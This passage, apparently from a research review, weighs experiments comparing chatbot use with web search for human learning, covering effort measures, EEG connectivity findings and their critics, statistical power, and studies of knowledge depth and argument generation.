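
The study of debated topics by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues shows how much judgement goes into such measures. The researchers avoided a quiz because its questions might have told participants what to look for, and because it is hard to write an objective test on school uniforms. Instead, they asked for arguments before and after the search, planning to subtract one count from the other. But most participants did not repeat their earlier arguments in the second list, which made the subtraction meaningless, so the researchers counted new arguments. The same problem affects studies that score a single list written after the task, since people leave out things they know.

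They also scored each participant's explanation of their opinion from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and two for the perspectives it mentioned. Chatbot users averaged 2.82 and searchers 2.85. The scale is coarse for a text of two to five sentences, and someone who could have argued the case at length may have seen no reason to do so for £3.39. The researchers stress that reasoning scores depend partly on how willing people are to write down their thoughts. If one tool leaves people more tired or less interested, they will write less, and their short texts will look like shallow learning.

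Written advice is hard to interpret on its own because its length and detail may reflect understanding, motivation or both. A study is more convincing if it combines measures with different weaknesses, such as free writing and a short transfer question, and gives at least one of them after a delay.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Random assignment makes the people in the two groups comparable, but it does nothing about the other differences between the tools. The main ones are these:

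- The facts available. If the chatbot leaves out reefs and the web pages discuss them, searchers will know more about reefs for reasons that have nothing to do with mental effort. Melumad and Yun dealt with this in one experiment by giving both groups the same facts.
- The time spent. Researchers can fix it or leave it free, and the choice changes the question. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues left it free, and their chatbot users took almost half as long again as the searchers. Equal learning in unequal time can mean that one tool is less efficient.
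- The platform. People may trust one company more than another, or know its product better. Comparing ChatGPT with Google changes the brand and the page design along with the type of answer.
- The amount of reading. One answer may run to 300 words and five web pages to 5,000. Longer reading offers more to learn and more chance to lose interest.
- A reason to care. A person with a rash reads about sunscreen differently from one who is paid to. Craik and Tulving's bonus payments had no effect, but in their experiment the task fixed what students did with each word. People using a search tool choose for themselves whether to skim or compare, so motivation has more room to matter.
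- Prior knowledge. A familiar topic can leave both groups with little to learn. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues suspect that this limited the gains in their study, since most people have already heard the arguments about social media.

No single experiment can hold all of these constant and still resemble ordinary use. If people use a chatbot because it saves them twenty minutes, making them spend those twenty minutes anyway removes the time saving that might harm their learning. It might also remove the benefit, since they could have spent the time on something else. A study with fixed time shows what people can learn from each tool in that period, while one that lets them decide when to stop shows what they learn when the choice is theirs.

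### One variable or many

The American educational psychologist Richard Clark raised this problem in 1983, when researchers were comparing computer lessons and television with ordinary teaching. He argued that media do not cause learning any more than the truck that delivers groceries improves people's diet. He thought learning came from the teaching method, such as giving examples or asking questions, and that teachers could use any method in more than one medium. When studies found that students learned more from computers, Clark pointed out that different people had often prepared the lessons being compared. The advantage shrank when the same teacher prepared both versions or when the novelty had time to wear off.

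Robert Kozma, an American researcher on educational technology, replied in the 1990s that this argument separates things that learners encounter together. A medium has capabilities that make some ways of thinking easier than others. A computer simulation lets a pupil change the force on an object and watch what happens, while a printed page can only describe it. Kozma wanted researchers to study how learners use a medium's capabilities instead of asking whether media influence learning.

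Clark's argument applies well to chatbots. A chatbot can set a quiz, withhold the answer or list five conflicting sources, and a search engine can lead to a single polished article that already compares the sources. Comparing chatbots with search therefore changes many variables at once, including who picks the sources, how many texts there are, how long they are, whether the reader can ask follow-up questions, and how confident the answer sounds. To find out which of these matters, a researcher would need more than two groups. One could read the web pages, another an LLM's summary of those pages, and a third a summary of the same length by a human expert. If both summary groups understood less than the first, the cause would be reading a summary, regardless of whether an LLM or a human wrote it.

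But Kozma is right about what people do. Few users ask a chatbot to withhold its answer, and someone choosing between two apps chooses the whole package. Comparing whole packages helps that person choose, at least until the apps are redesigned, but it can't show a teacher or designer what to change.

The content of the package differs too. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 LLMs about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and worded each request in 200 ways. They used software to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and to group the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated diversity with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

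D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of what it writes and the other three for 5% each, D is about 1.8, because a reader will mostly see the same claim. The researchers ran the same analysis on up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The web pages scored 3,110 on average, while the most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so the web pages were at least 18.7% more diverse than any model tested. Models that answered from memory averaged about 940, and giving them retrieved web pages added roughly 660.

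The gap may well have narrowed since, because diversity had been rising for about three years in most of the model families tested. The study also compared 200 answers with 40 pages, far more than a person would normally read. Someone who reads one long answer may find more distinct claims than someone who opens two similar pages. False claims add to diversity as much as true ones, so Wright and colleagues caution that the measure should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the two tools offer the same content. If searchers in an experiment list more varied points than chatbot users, they may simply have had more varied points to read.

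### How many people a study needs

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a real difference if too few people take part. Suppose that scores on a test of understanding have a standard deviation of 10 points and that searchers truly score 5 points higher, so d = 0.5. A useful approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 sets the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. With d = 0.5, n is 16 / 0.5², or 64 people per group and 128 in all. In a study of that size, random variation typically moves the measured gap about 1.8 points from the true gap, and the measured gap has to reach about 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the study will find a significant difference about four times in five.

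With 30 people per group, the gap needed for statistical significance rises to about 5.2 points, and the study detects the difference only about half the time. When it does, it overestimates the difference, because an accurate estimate would be too small to reach significance. Detecting a small difference takes much larger groups, about 400 people each if d is 0.2.

A poor measure, like a small sample, makes a real difference harder to detect. If careless scoring raises the standard deviation from 10 to 14 points, the same 5-point gap becomes d = 0.36, and each group needs about 125 people instead of 64. Testing several outcomes also raises the number needed. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues also planned for d = 0.5, but they halved the p-value they would accept because they had two hypotheses, and they wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect. Those choices raised the total from 128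 to 202. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer had 91 students, which gives roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.5 on any one measure.

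## Mental effort: what has been measured

Premise 2 is that people make less mental effort when learning from a chatbot than when searching the web. Nobody can observe mental effort directly, so researchers either ask people how hard they worked or record bodily signs that tend to change when people think hard.

### The instruments

The most widely used instrument is a single question, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992. After a task, people rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Answering takes seconds, but a single rating doesn't distinguish effort spent on dead links from effort spent on the subject. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, add that people judge their effort by their own standards. Ratings given at the end of a task also tend to be higher than the average of those given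 during it.

Klepsch and colleagues wrote a questionnaire that measures each kind of cognitive load separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For intrinsic load, people rate statements such as "This task was very complex." For extraneous load, they rate how exhausting it was to find the important information. For germane load, they rate how hard they tried to understand the overall context as well as the details.

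De Jong doubted that students could tell the three kinds of load apart, and the first trial partly confirmed this. The researchers gave 97 students a set of tasks, each designed to be high or low in one kind of load. An easy one read "The day after tomorrow will be Saturday. Which day was yesterday?", and a hard one used a longer chain of days. Ratings of intrinsic and extraneous load rose and fell as intended, but ratings of germane load hardly changed. They averaged 4.68 for tasks designed to require little germane load and 4.88 for tasks designed to require a lot. Only students who had first heard a half-hour lecture on the theory could tell the two apart (2.57 and 5.15).

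The researchers then rewrote the germane load statements. In a second study, students who had not had the lecture gave the two types of task average ratings of 3.44 and 3.75 on these statements, a difference of d = 0.35. Their ratings differed more between tasks with high and low intrinsic load (d = 0.73) and between tasks with high and low extraneous load (d = 0.94). The questionnaire is therefore weakest at measuring germane load, the kind of effort that matters most to the argument about chatbots.

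Bodily measures don't rely on people judging their own mental effort, but they have other problems. Pupils widen slightly when people hold more in mind. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls under mental strain. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the tiny voltages produced by brain activity.

| Instrument | Main strength | What it cannot show |
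|---|---|---|
| Paas scale | Takes seconds | Which kind of effort people made |
| Klepsch questionnaire | Asks about the three loads separately | Small differences in germane load |
| Pupil size | Follows effort from moment to moment | Whether thought, dim light or excitement widened the pupil |
| Heart-rate variability | Does not interrupt the task | Whether strain, breathing or movement changed the heartbeat |
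| EEG | Registers changes within milliseconds | What the person is thinking about, or exactly where in the brain |

Klepsch and colleagues point out that none of the bodily measures can separate intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. A student's pupils might be wide because the student is struggling with a badly written page or because the student has just understood why sprays differ from creams.

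### Twenty minutes on sunscreen

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer ran an early direct test of premise 2 in April and May 2023. They randomly assigned 47 of their students to Google and 44 to ChatGPT, and asked them to advise an imaginary friend who liked mineral sunscreen but worried about nanoparticles. Everyone had exactly 20 minutes for research. Straight afterwards, the students filled in a seven-statement version of the Klepsch questionnaire, so that the effort of writing would not affect their ratings. They then wrote their advice without web pages, chats or notes.

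| Measure | Web search | Chatbot | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.00 | 0.6 |
| Intrinsic load (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 3.16 | 0.8 |
| Germane load (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 3.14 | 1.2 |
| Relevant points in the justification (0 to 7) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 0.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The values of d are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. For germane load, the means differ by 1.65 points and the standard deviation within the groups is about 1.36, so d is 1.65 / 1.36, or about 1.2. The estimates are rough because there were only 91 students. The true d for the justifications, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1.

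The score for the justifications counts how many of seven points a student mentioned:

- There are few or no known risks, or the advantages outweigh them.
- A coating on the particles can reduce the risk.
- The risk arises only on damaged skin.
- Sprays are risky because people can inhale the particles.
- The risks are high or uncertain.
- The advantage of nanoparticles is only cosmetic.
- Mineral sunscreen without nanoparticles is an alternative.

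No student mentioned more than four points. On average, students who used a search engine mentioned about two-thirds of a point more than those who used a chatbot. The score measures breadth, although Stadler, Bannert and Sailer describe this as a difference in the quality of reasoning. A student who explained at length why inhaled particles do harm earned one point, as did a student who mentioned the risk in half a sentence.

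The researchers also expected ChatGPT to make the students' advice more uniform, but found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.41). Of the 44 chatbot users, 28 recommended the sunscreen and 9 advised against it. Of the 47 searchers, 24 recommended it and 15 advised against it. The sample is too small to rule out that ChatGPT made the advice somewhat more uniform.

### Did lower germane load cause the weaker answers?

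Stadler, Bannert and Sailer suggest that ChatGPT made the research so easy that students had little reason to work through the content, and so offered fewer points afterwards. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the tool into a part that runs through germane load and a part that does not. The standardised effect through germane load was 0.15 (p = 0.020), and the remaining effect was 0.19 (p = 0.095). They call this full mediation because the remaining effect was not significant.

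That label is too strong. By these estimates, germane load accounts for less than half of the effect. The rest was not statistically significant, but the sample was only 91 students. The analysis was also exploratory, and the researchers assigned students to a tool, not to a level of germane load. A keen student may therefore both report more effort and write a fuller answer, even if the effort made no difference to the answer.

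It is also unclear what the germane scale measured. The article gives "it is difficult to connect the central content with each other" as an example of its statements, but in the list that Klepsch and colleagues published, this statement measures extraneous load. The mistake may be only in the article's wording. If the statement did count towards the germane score, the largest difference in the study partly reflects searchers' greater difficulty in connecting what they had read, rather than greater effort to understand it. The questionnaire had seven statements, so it could also be either the original version, whose germane statements failed their trial, or the revised version without an optional item.

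Students who gave a high rating on one of the three load scales also tended to give high ratings on the other two, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.56. Some of them may simply have been reporting how hard the whole task felt. Students who reported more extraneous load mentioned slightly more points (r = 0.25), although in theory this kind of load should hinder learning. Part of that correlation arises because the searchers scored higher on both measures.

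The chatbot users' lower intrinsic load (d = 0.8) is also hard to explain. The two groups should have had about the same intrinsic load, because they had the same question to answer and similar prior knowledge, with about three of eight questions right on a nanotechnology test. Either the ratings reflect a general feeling of ease, or the chatbot gave its users simpler material than the searchers found.

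Simpler material would also explain the justifications, even if effort did not differ. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered from its training data. If its answers never mentioned coatings or damaged skin, a chatbot user could have concentrated for the full 20 minutes and still missed those points. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer did not analyse the chats, a gap they leave for later research. Melumad and Yun avoided this problem by giving both groups the same facts.

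The session length was fixed, so some chatbot users may have had all they wanted after five minutes and spent the other fifteen waiting, as the researchers acknowledge. If so, their low ratings would partly reflect idle time. This would support premise 4, that learners do not spend the saved effort on the material. These students had time to ask about children's skin or to test themselves on what they had read, but their answers suggest that few of them used it well.

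The experiment is therefore good evidence for premise 2, that students found the chatbot easier. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of effort fell, and even weaker evidence that this drop caused the thinner justifications.

### A later test with twelve questions

Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, repeated the comparison with a different kind of task. They randomly assigned 60 adults in Quebec to web search or a chatbot and analysed the results of 56. Each person answered twelve questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, in 75 to 100 words. They had up to ten minutes per question and could move on sooner. Searchers used Google without AI summaries. The chatbot group used Phi-3, a small LLM, and could check its answers on the web.

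After each answer, people rated their effort from 1 to 5. Searchers averaged 2.8 and chatbot users 2.2 (d of about 0.75). At the end, everyone completed the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire with a separate scale for each source of strain. Searchers rated the mental demand of the task at 5.7 out of 10 and chatbot users at 4.4 (d of about 0.6). Ratings of time pressure and overall effort on this questionnaire were also higher for searchers, but these differences were not statistically significant.

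One question about effort gave a significant result and another did not. This may be because the first is an average of twelve ratings, each made while the work was fresh in mind, while the second is a single judgement about a session that could last two hours, so it contains more random error. The researchers' Bayesian analysis, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, found moderate evidence of a difference for the twelve ratings and weak evidence for mental demand.

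This experiment addresses two of the doubts about the sunscreen study. Participants did not have to wait for a set time to end, so idle time cannot explain the chatbot users' lower effort ratings. Chatbot users' answers contained 54% of the expected content and searchers' answers 53%, so the chatbot users did not report less effort merely because they had found less. However, both groups had their tools available while writing, so these scores measure assisted performance. The groups did not differ significantly on a surprise memory test.

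The effort ratings are low for both tools, with 2.8 out of 5 only about the middle of the scale. Searchers copied and pasted 49% of their answers whole, compared with 58% for chatbot users, so for many answers using a chatbot could save little thinking.

The two experiments used different chatbots, tasks and questionnaires, but in both, people reported less mental effort with a chatbot than with a search engine, by a moderate to large margin. Both relied on self-reports, and participants knew which tool they were using, so those who expected a chatbot to be easy may have rated it as easy.

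### Brain activity while writing essays

The best-known study of chatbots and mental effort used EEG to avoid this reliance on self-reports. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) report on 54 students and recent graduates from five universities around Boston, who wrote essays in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Another could use any website except a chatbot, with Google's AI answers turned off. The third had no tools.

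Each person came to three sessions over four months and wrote one essay per session, with a 20-minute limit. They gave their opinions on topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test, such as whether having too many choices is a problem. Nobody had to research an unfamiliar subject, so the experiment studied writing and provides only indirect evidence about learning.

The participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes. The researchers estimated connectivity, meaning how much the signal at one electrode helps to predict the signal at another a moment later. They did this for every pair of electrodes and for several frequency bands, from slow rhythms (delta and theta) to faster ones (alpha and beta). They did not measure how active each part of the brain was. Earlier research links theta rhythms at the front of the head to working memory load.

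Kosmyna and colleagues report that brain connectivity was strongest without a tool, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. In the theta band, 22 connections were stronger in the no-tool group than in the search-engine group, and only 4 were weaker. When they compared the no-tool and ChatGPT groups, 65 theta connections were stronger without a tool and 29 were stronger with ChatGPT, although they also write in the same passage that no theta connection was stronger with ChatGPT.

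The pattern is less consistent in other bands. In the beta band, 11 connections were stronger in the search group and 7 were stronger in the group without a tool. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands. The study's results are therefore mixed on the comparison between ChatGPT and search, which is the one that matters for premise 2.

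### What critics of the EEG study found

Stanković and colleagues call the data set valuable but argue that it cannot support the researchers' conclusions. They object mainly to the number of participants and the number of tests. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a moderate effect, roughly three times as many as took part. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used two to four essays per group.

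With 32 electrodes there are 1,024 possible pairings, and the researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses on them. Even if the tools made no difference, about 5% of the tests would come out significant by chance, or about 50 in 1,000. These false positives would tend to point the same way, because neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals. Kosmyna and colleagues report using a statistical correction where they made multiple comparisons, but according to Stanković and colleagues, the preprint does not make clear how strict the correction was or which results it covered.

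A second objection is that a low count of "significant connections" does not establish that a group's brain activity was weaker overall. A connection counts as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count shows only that few of the group's connections were stronger than the other group's.

The researchers have softened their own claims. In the preprint's summary, they warn of "a likely decrease in learning skills", but on the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann write of the need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills". They call the findings preliminary and list limitations, including the small sample from one area, the use of only one chatbot, and EEG's inability to precisely locate activity deep in the brain, for instance in the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. The website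 predates the comment by Stanković and colleagues and does not address its statistical points.

### Quoting one's own essay

After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Newspapers covered the results almost as much as the brain recordings. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group failed to quote a sentence correctly.

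| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The difference in the first session is far too large to be due to chance. By the second session, people knew the question was coming, and most ChatGPT users could answer it. If ChatGPT users and searchers did not really differ, a gap at least as large as the second session's would still appear about two times in three, and one at least as large as the third session's about one time in four. ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to, much as students in the offloading experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues remembered more when they expected a test.

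Quoting is also a poor sign of understanding. A person who pasted in a paragraph has little reason to remember its exact wording, but may still be able to explain its argument. The researchers also asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the preprint gives no results for that question.

### The fourth session

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Nine former ChatGPT users wrote without a tool, and nine people from the no-tool group used ChatGPT. The search group did not take part. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity in the alpha and beta bands than the no-tool group had reached in its later sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as "under-engagement", and this finding is the main basis for the claim in the study's subtitle that using an AI assistant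 builds up a "cognitive debt".

The comparison was uneven because the no-tool group had already practised writing unaided, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time in the study. A fairer benchmark is the no-tool group's first session. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was higher than the no-tool group's had been in that session.

The topics were a further complication, because participants chose from questions they had already written about. All nine people from the no-tool group recognised all three of their questions, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. An article on the medical website Peter Attia MD argues that the former ChatGPT users were bound to be at a disadvantage because they had engaged less with the topics the first time, and compares them to pupils who have copied their homework all term. On this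 reading, the results imply only that they had missed some practice, not that the chatbot had weakened their ability to think.

Even the quoting results from this session are unclear. According to the preprint's results section, seven of the nine people who now wrote without a tool quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine who now used ChatGPT. Stanković and colleagues found that the difference is reversed in the discussion section. If the results section is right, most former ChatGPT users could quote their essays as soon as they wrote the sentences themselves.

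### Why connectivity does not measure learning

Stanković and colleagues mention shifts of attention, a change of strategy and low motivation as possible causes of lower connectivity. The three groups also used their eyes and hands differently. Kosmyna and colleagues link some of the searchers' beta connections to looking at pages and scrolling, neither of which teaches the topic.

Practice can lower connectivity too. Connectivity fell in later sessions among people who kept using the same tool, and Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that their brains had become more efficient at a familiar task. A drop could therefore mean that someone is thinking less or that they have become better at the task, and the recording alone is not enough to tell which.

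Even a perfect measure of effort would not show how much people learned. Worked examples help novices learn by reducing their effort, so EEG might well show weaker brain connectivity in the group that learned more.

In the study, people who used a search engine had weaker connectivity than people without a tool in most of the comparisons, but the two groups quoted their essays about equally well in every session.

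## Understanding: what people can explain afterwards

Making less effort harms learners only if they understand less afterwards, so researchers have to ask people what they can explain after they stop using the tool. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun have gathered the most evidence that chatbot users gain shallower knowledge, in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Two other teams, at research institutes in Cologne and Daegu, tested understanding in different ways and found no significant difference between chatbot users and searchers.

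### Advice to a friend

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first of the seven experiments. The researchers asked 1,104 participants to imagine that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They randomly assigned each participant to research the subject with Google or ChatGPT, then asked them to write advice to the friend. According to Melumad, participants could keep searching or prompting for as long as they liked.

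Two invented replies illustrate what shallow and deep advice might look like:

- "Pick a sunny spot, use good soil, water regularly and start with easy vegetables."
- "Your only sunny strip is by the wall, so put the bed there. Sow lettuce in April, because hot weather makes it bitter, and plant beans in the same row once you have picked it."

The advice about sunny spots and good soil would suit almost any garden. A person writing the advice about lettuce and beans has to know why the timing matters and apply that knowledge to a particular garden.

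Across the experiments, people who read an AI summary differed from those who used a search engine on every kind of measure that Melumad and Hedrih report. Factors other than shallower knowledge could explain most of these differences.

| Measure | Chatbot users compared with searchers | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on research | Less | One summary is quicker to read |
| Self-rated learning | Fewer new things | Searchers may count the work of searching as learning |
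| Effort put into the advice | Less thought, less writing time | Lower interest in the task |
| Length of the advice | Shorter | Lower interest in the task |
| Facts in the advice | Fewer | Shorter texts have room for fewer facts |
| Similarity of different people's advice | Greater | Chatbot users may have read similar answers |
| Feeling that the advice is one's own | Weaker | The wording came largely from the chatbot |

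Chatbot users rated their learning lower than searchers rated theirs. People often mistake easy reading for learning, which might have led chatbot users to overrate how much they had learned, so their lower ratings are more informative than they may seem.

Counting the facts in a text may add little to measuring its length. If one person writes 120 words with six facts and another writes 80 words with four, both give five facts per 100 words. The longer text contains more knowledge, but its writer may only have kept going for longer.

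Melumad and Hedrih give the direction of these differences but not their size, which is a serious gap because the samples were so large. The approximation n ≈ 16 / d² can be turned round to give the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

d ≈ 4 / √n

If the garden experiment split its 552 people into two equal groups, this comes to 4 / √552, or about 0.17. With a true difference that small, a randomly chosen searcher would score higher than a randomly chosen chatbot user about 55 times in 100. The direction of the findings is well supported, but the loss of understanding could therefore be anything from slight to large.

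### How alike the advice was

Melumad and Yun also compared the texts with each other, because people who have thought a subject through for themselves should have something of their own to tell a friend. A common way to compare the meaning of two texts is to have software turn each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of lists a and b is then:

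similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose one person's advice is (3, 4) and another's is (4, 3). The top line is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. If a third person's advice is mostly about slugs and its list is (5, 0), its similarity to the first is only 15 / 25, or 0.6.

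Searchers' advice was more varied than chatbot users' advice. Variety helps people who ask several friends for advice, since they gain little if every friend gives the same five tips. It is weaker evidence of what each writer understood, because a gardener who gives standard advice may fully understand the reasons for it, and an unusual tip may be wrong.

### The same facts as links or as a summary

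ChatGPT users may have given thinner advice because ChatGPT had offered them a narrower range of information. Melumad and Yun tested this in a second gardening experiment with 1,979 people. Everyone typed a single query, but whatever they typed, they saw the same prepared facts, either as a list of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still had shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures.

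This is the most valuable of the seven experiments for the argument about chatbots because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It also answers part of Richard Clark's objection to media comparisons, since the content stayed the same and mainly its form changed.

However, two groups given the same facts do not necessarily read the same facts. Everyone in the summary group had the same text. But if the list of links has six entries and each searcher opens two at random, there is a 40% chance that two searchers will have no page in common. When that happens, their advice will differ even if neither has thought harder about the subject than someone who read the summary.

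The same reasoning makes the result on the number of facts more impressive. A searcher who opened only two of the links saw only some of the facts, while the summary showed all of them on one screen. If searchers still passed on more facts, they must have remembered more of what they read or written it down more carefully.

Allowing only one query also made both tools less like the real ones. Chatbot users could not ask a follow-up question, such as what grows in shade, and searchers could not improve their keywords. The experiment therefore compares reading a summary with reading from links, and a person who questions a chatbot for ten minutes may learn more than the participants who read a summary.

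### Google with and without the summary

In a third experiment, Melumad and Yun had everyone use Google to learn how to lead a healthier life. Some people used the standard links and others used AI Overviews. Those who read the AI summary again gave thinner advice afterwards, so the choice of platform alone cannot explain the difference.

The researchers then showed this advice to 1,501 other people, who did not know which kind of result each writer had used. Melumad reports that these readers found the advice from summary users less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it. The result is useful because the readers had no stake in the comparison and were not judging their own learning.

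Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, an interview with Melumad, gives the impression that readers preferred the searchers' advice even when both groups had started from identical facts. According to Hedrih, the readers rated advice from the experiment on healthy living, in which both groups used Google, while the identical facts were used in the gardening experiment. If Hedrih is right, some of the readers' preference could come from differences in what Google's links and its summary contained.

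Readers also saw only the text, so they could not tell whether someone who wrote two sentences had nothing more to say or had lost interest. They may have preferred the searchers' advice because it was longer.

### An answer with links to its sources

Many chatbots now link to web pages in their answers. Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that did this, and its users still developed shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that roughly 800 people took part in this experiment and that only about one in four clicked on a link. Melumad concludes that once people had the summary, they were not motivated to look further.

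The experiment shows fairly well what happens when a company adds links and lets people choose whether to use them, but it shows much less about the people who opened them. Suppose that on some test, chatbot users who ignore the links score 8 points lower than searchers, while those who open them score just as well as searchers. If a quarter open a link, the average gap is still 0.75 × 8, or 6 points. The researchers would find that most of the gap remained, even though the links had closed it for everyone who used them.

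To test whether opening links helps chatbot users learn, a researcher could randomly require half of them to open two of the links. Comparing people who chose to click with those who didn't would not answer the question, because curious people are more likely to click and would probably have learned more anyway. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who commented on the work for Science News Explores, expects that following links or checking facts would bring some of the benefits of searching. He thinks the experiments show that people do not naturally use chatbots as well as they could.

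### Less knowledge or less interest

The main difficulty with Melumad and Yun's evidence, as with written advice generally, is that people may leave out things they learned. A chatbot user who writes down three facts about vegetable gardens may have learned only three, or may have learned eight and decided that three were enough for a hypothetical friend.

According to the theory, shallow knowledge lowers motivation. In Hedrih's account, people who know less feel less invested in giving advice, and so write less. But low motivation could also come first. Someone who receives a finished answer may see little point in rewriting it for a friend who could ask ChatGPT the same question. They would then write little and feel little ownership of the text, however well they understood the subject.

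Payment may have made this worse. Hedrih points out that participants received the same reward however good their advice was, so they had no financial reason to write more than the minimum. Searchers were paid the same way, and random assignment should have made the two groups equally motivated at the start, but the tool itself could still have changed how much people cared by the time they started writing.

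Melumad and Yun partly answer this, because the differences also appeared in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally. The results are therefore unlikely to come only from indifference to vegetables. But people who care a great deal about their own health may still care very little about writing a good paragraph for a researcher, particularly if they have already found out what they wanted to know.

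Two changes to the method would better separate knowledge from motivation. Researchers could pay participants for each correct fact they list. If chatbot users then listed as many as searchers, the gap in the advice would have come mostly from motivation. Researchers could also ask everyone to solve a new problem, such as what the friend should plant on a shady balcony. This needs only a short answer, so people who dislike writing would be at little disadvantage. The experiments collected the advice as soon as people had finished their research, so they also don't show how much either group would remember a month later.

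For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a thin explanation comes from low interest or missing knowledge. A colleague's thin summary of a new regulation is no more useful to its readers if the colleague understood the regulation in depth. The cause matters a great deal for a student who will sit an exam, because low interest in a practice task can disappear on the day of the exam, when it is too late to make up missing knowledge.

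### A test on public debates

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues expected to find the same kind of loss. They preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses and design before collecting data, and predicted that chatbot users would report fewer new arguments than searchers and reason less well about their opinions.

Each of the 194 participants received one of four statements: bottled water should be banned, social media is good for society, more people should become vegetarian, or students should have to wear uniforms. They listed arguments on both sides, rated how far they agreed and explained their view. They then researched the topic for as long as they liked, using either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or a search page with results from the Brave search engine. Afterwards, they did the writing tasks again.

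| Measure | Web search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Self-rated learning (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Certainty about own opinion (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.37 |
| People who kept the same opinion | 68% | 66% |
| Time with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

Neither prediction was confirmed. The differences in new arguments and in reasoning were not significant (p = 0.77 for reasoning). The margin of error for reasoning runs from about 0.3 points in favour of search to about 0.2 in favour of the chatbot, which rules out a large loss from using the chatbot on this scale.

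The only clear difference between the groups was in time. Searchers spent about 127 seconds for each new argument they later reported, and chatbot users spent about 173. On this measure, the chatbot was less efficient, despite its reputation for saving time. Chatbot users sent only 3.1 prompts on average, so they may have spent much of the extra time reading the replies.

Several features of the study may have hidden a real difference:

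- The participants listed arguments before they did any research. This may have shown both groups what they didn't know and what to look for, which people at home would have to work out for themselves.
- The topics were familiar, which left both groups with less to learn.
- The count of new arguments was not the measure that the researchers had preregistered.
- GPT-5 mini both wrote the chatbot's answers and scored the participants' texts. It might favour arguments in its own style. One of the researchers rescored 20 responses by hand and agreed with it almost perfectly on the arguments and completely on the reasoning, so any bias is probably small.
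- People wrote their answers immediately, when even shallow reading is still fresh.

The sample was also unusual, with about two-thirds of participants living in South Africa and 87% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues add that experienced online workers may guess what researchers want and adjust their behaviour, which could reduce the differences between tools. The same concern applies to the participants Melumad and Yun recruited on Prolific, the website both teams used.

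People with strong opinions reported fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used. Among chatbot users, those more willing to admit that they might be wrong also did worse, which is hard to explain. The researchers suggest from these patterns that the user may matter more than the tool for debates like these. They present this as an idea for later research, because they found no significant evidence that any of these traits changed the tool's effect.

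### Forty minutes on a university topic

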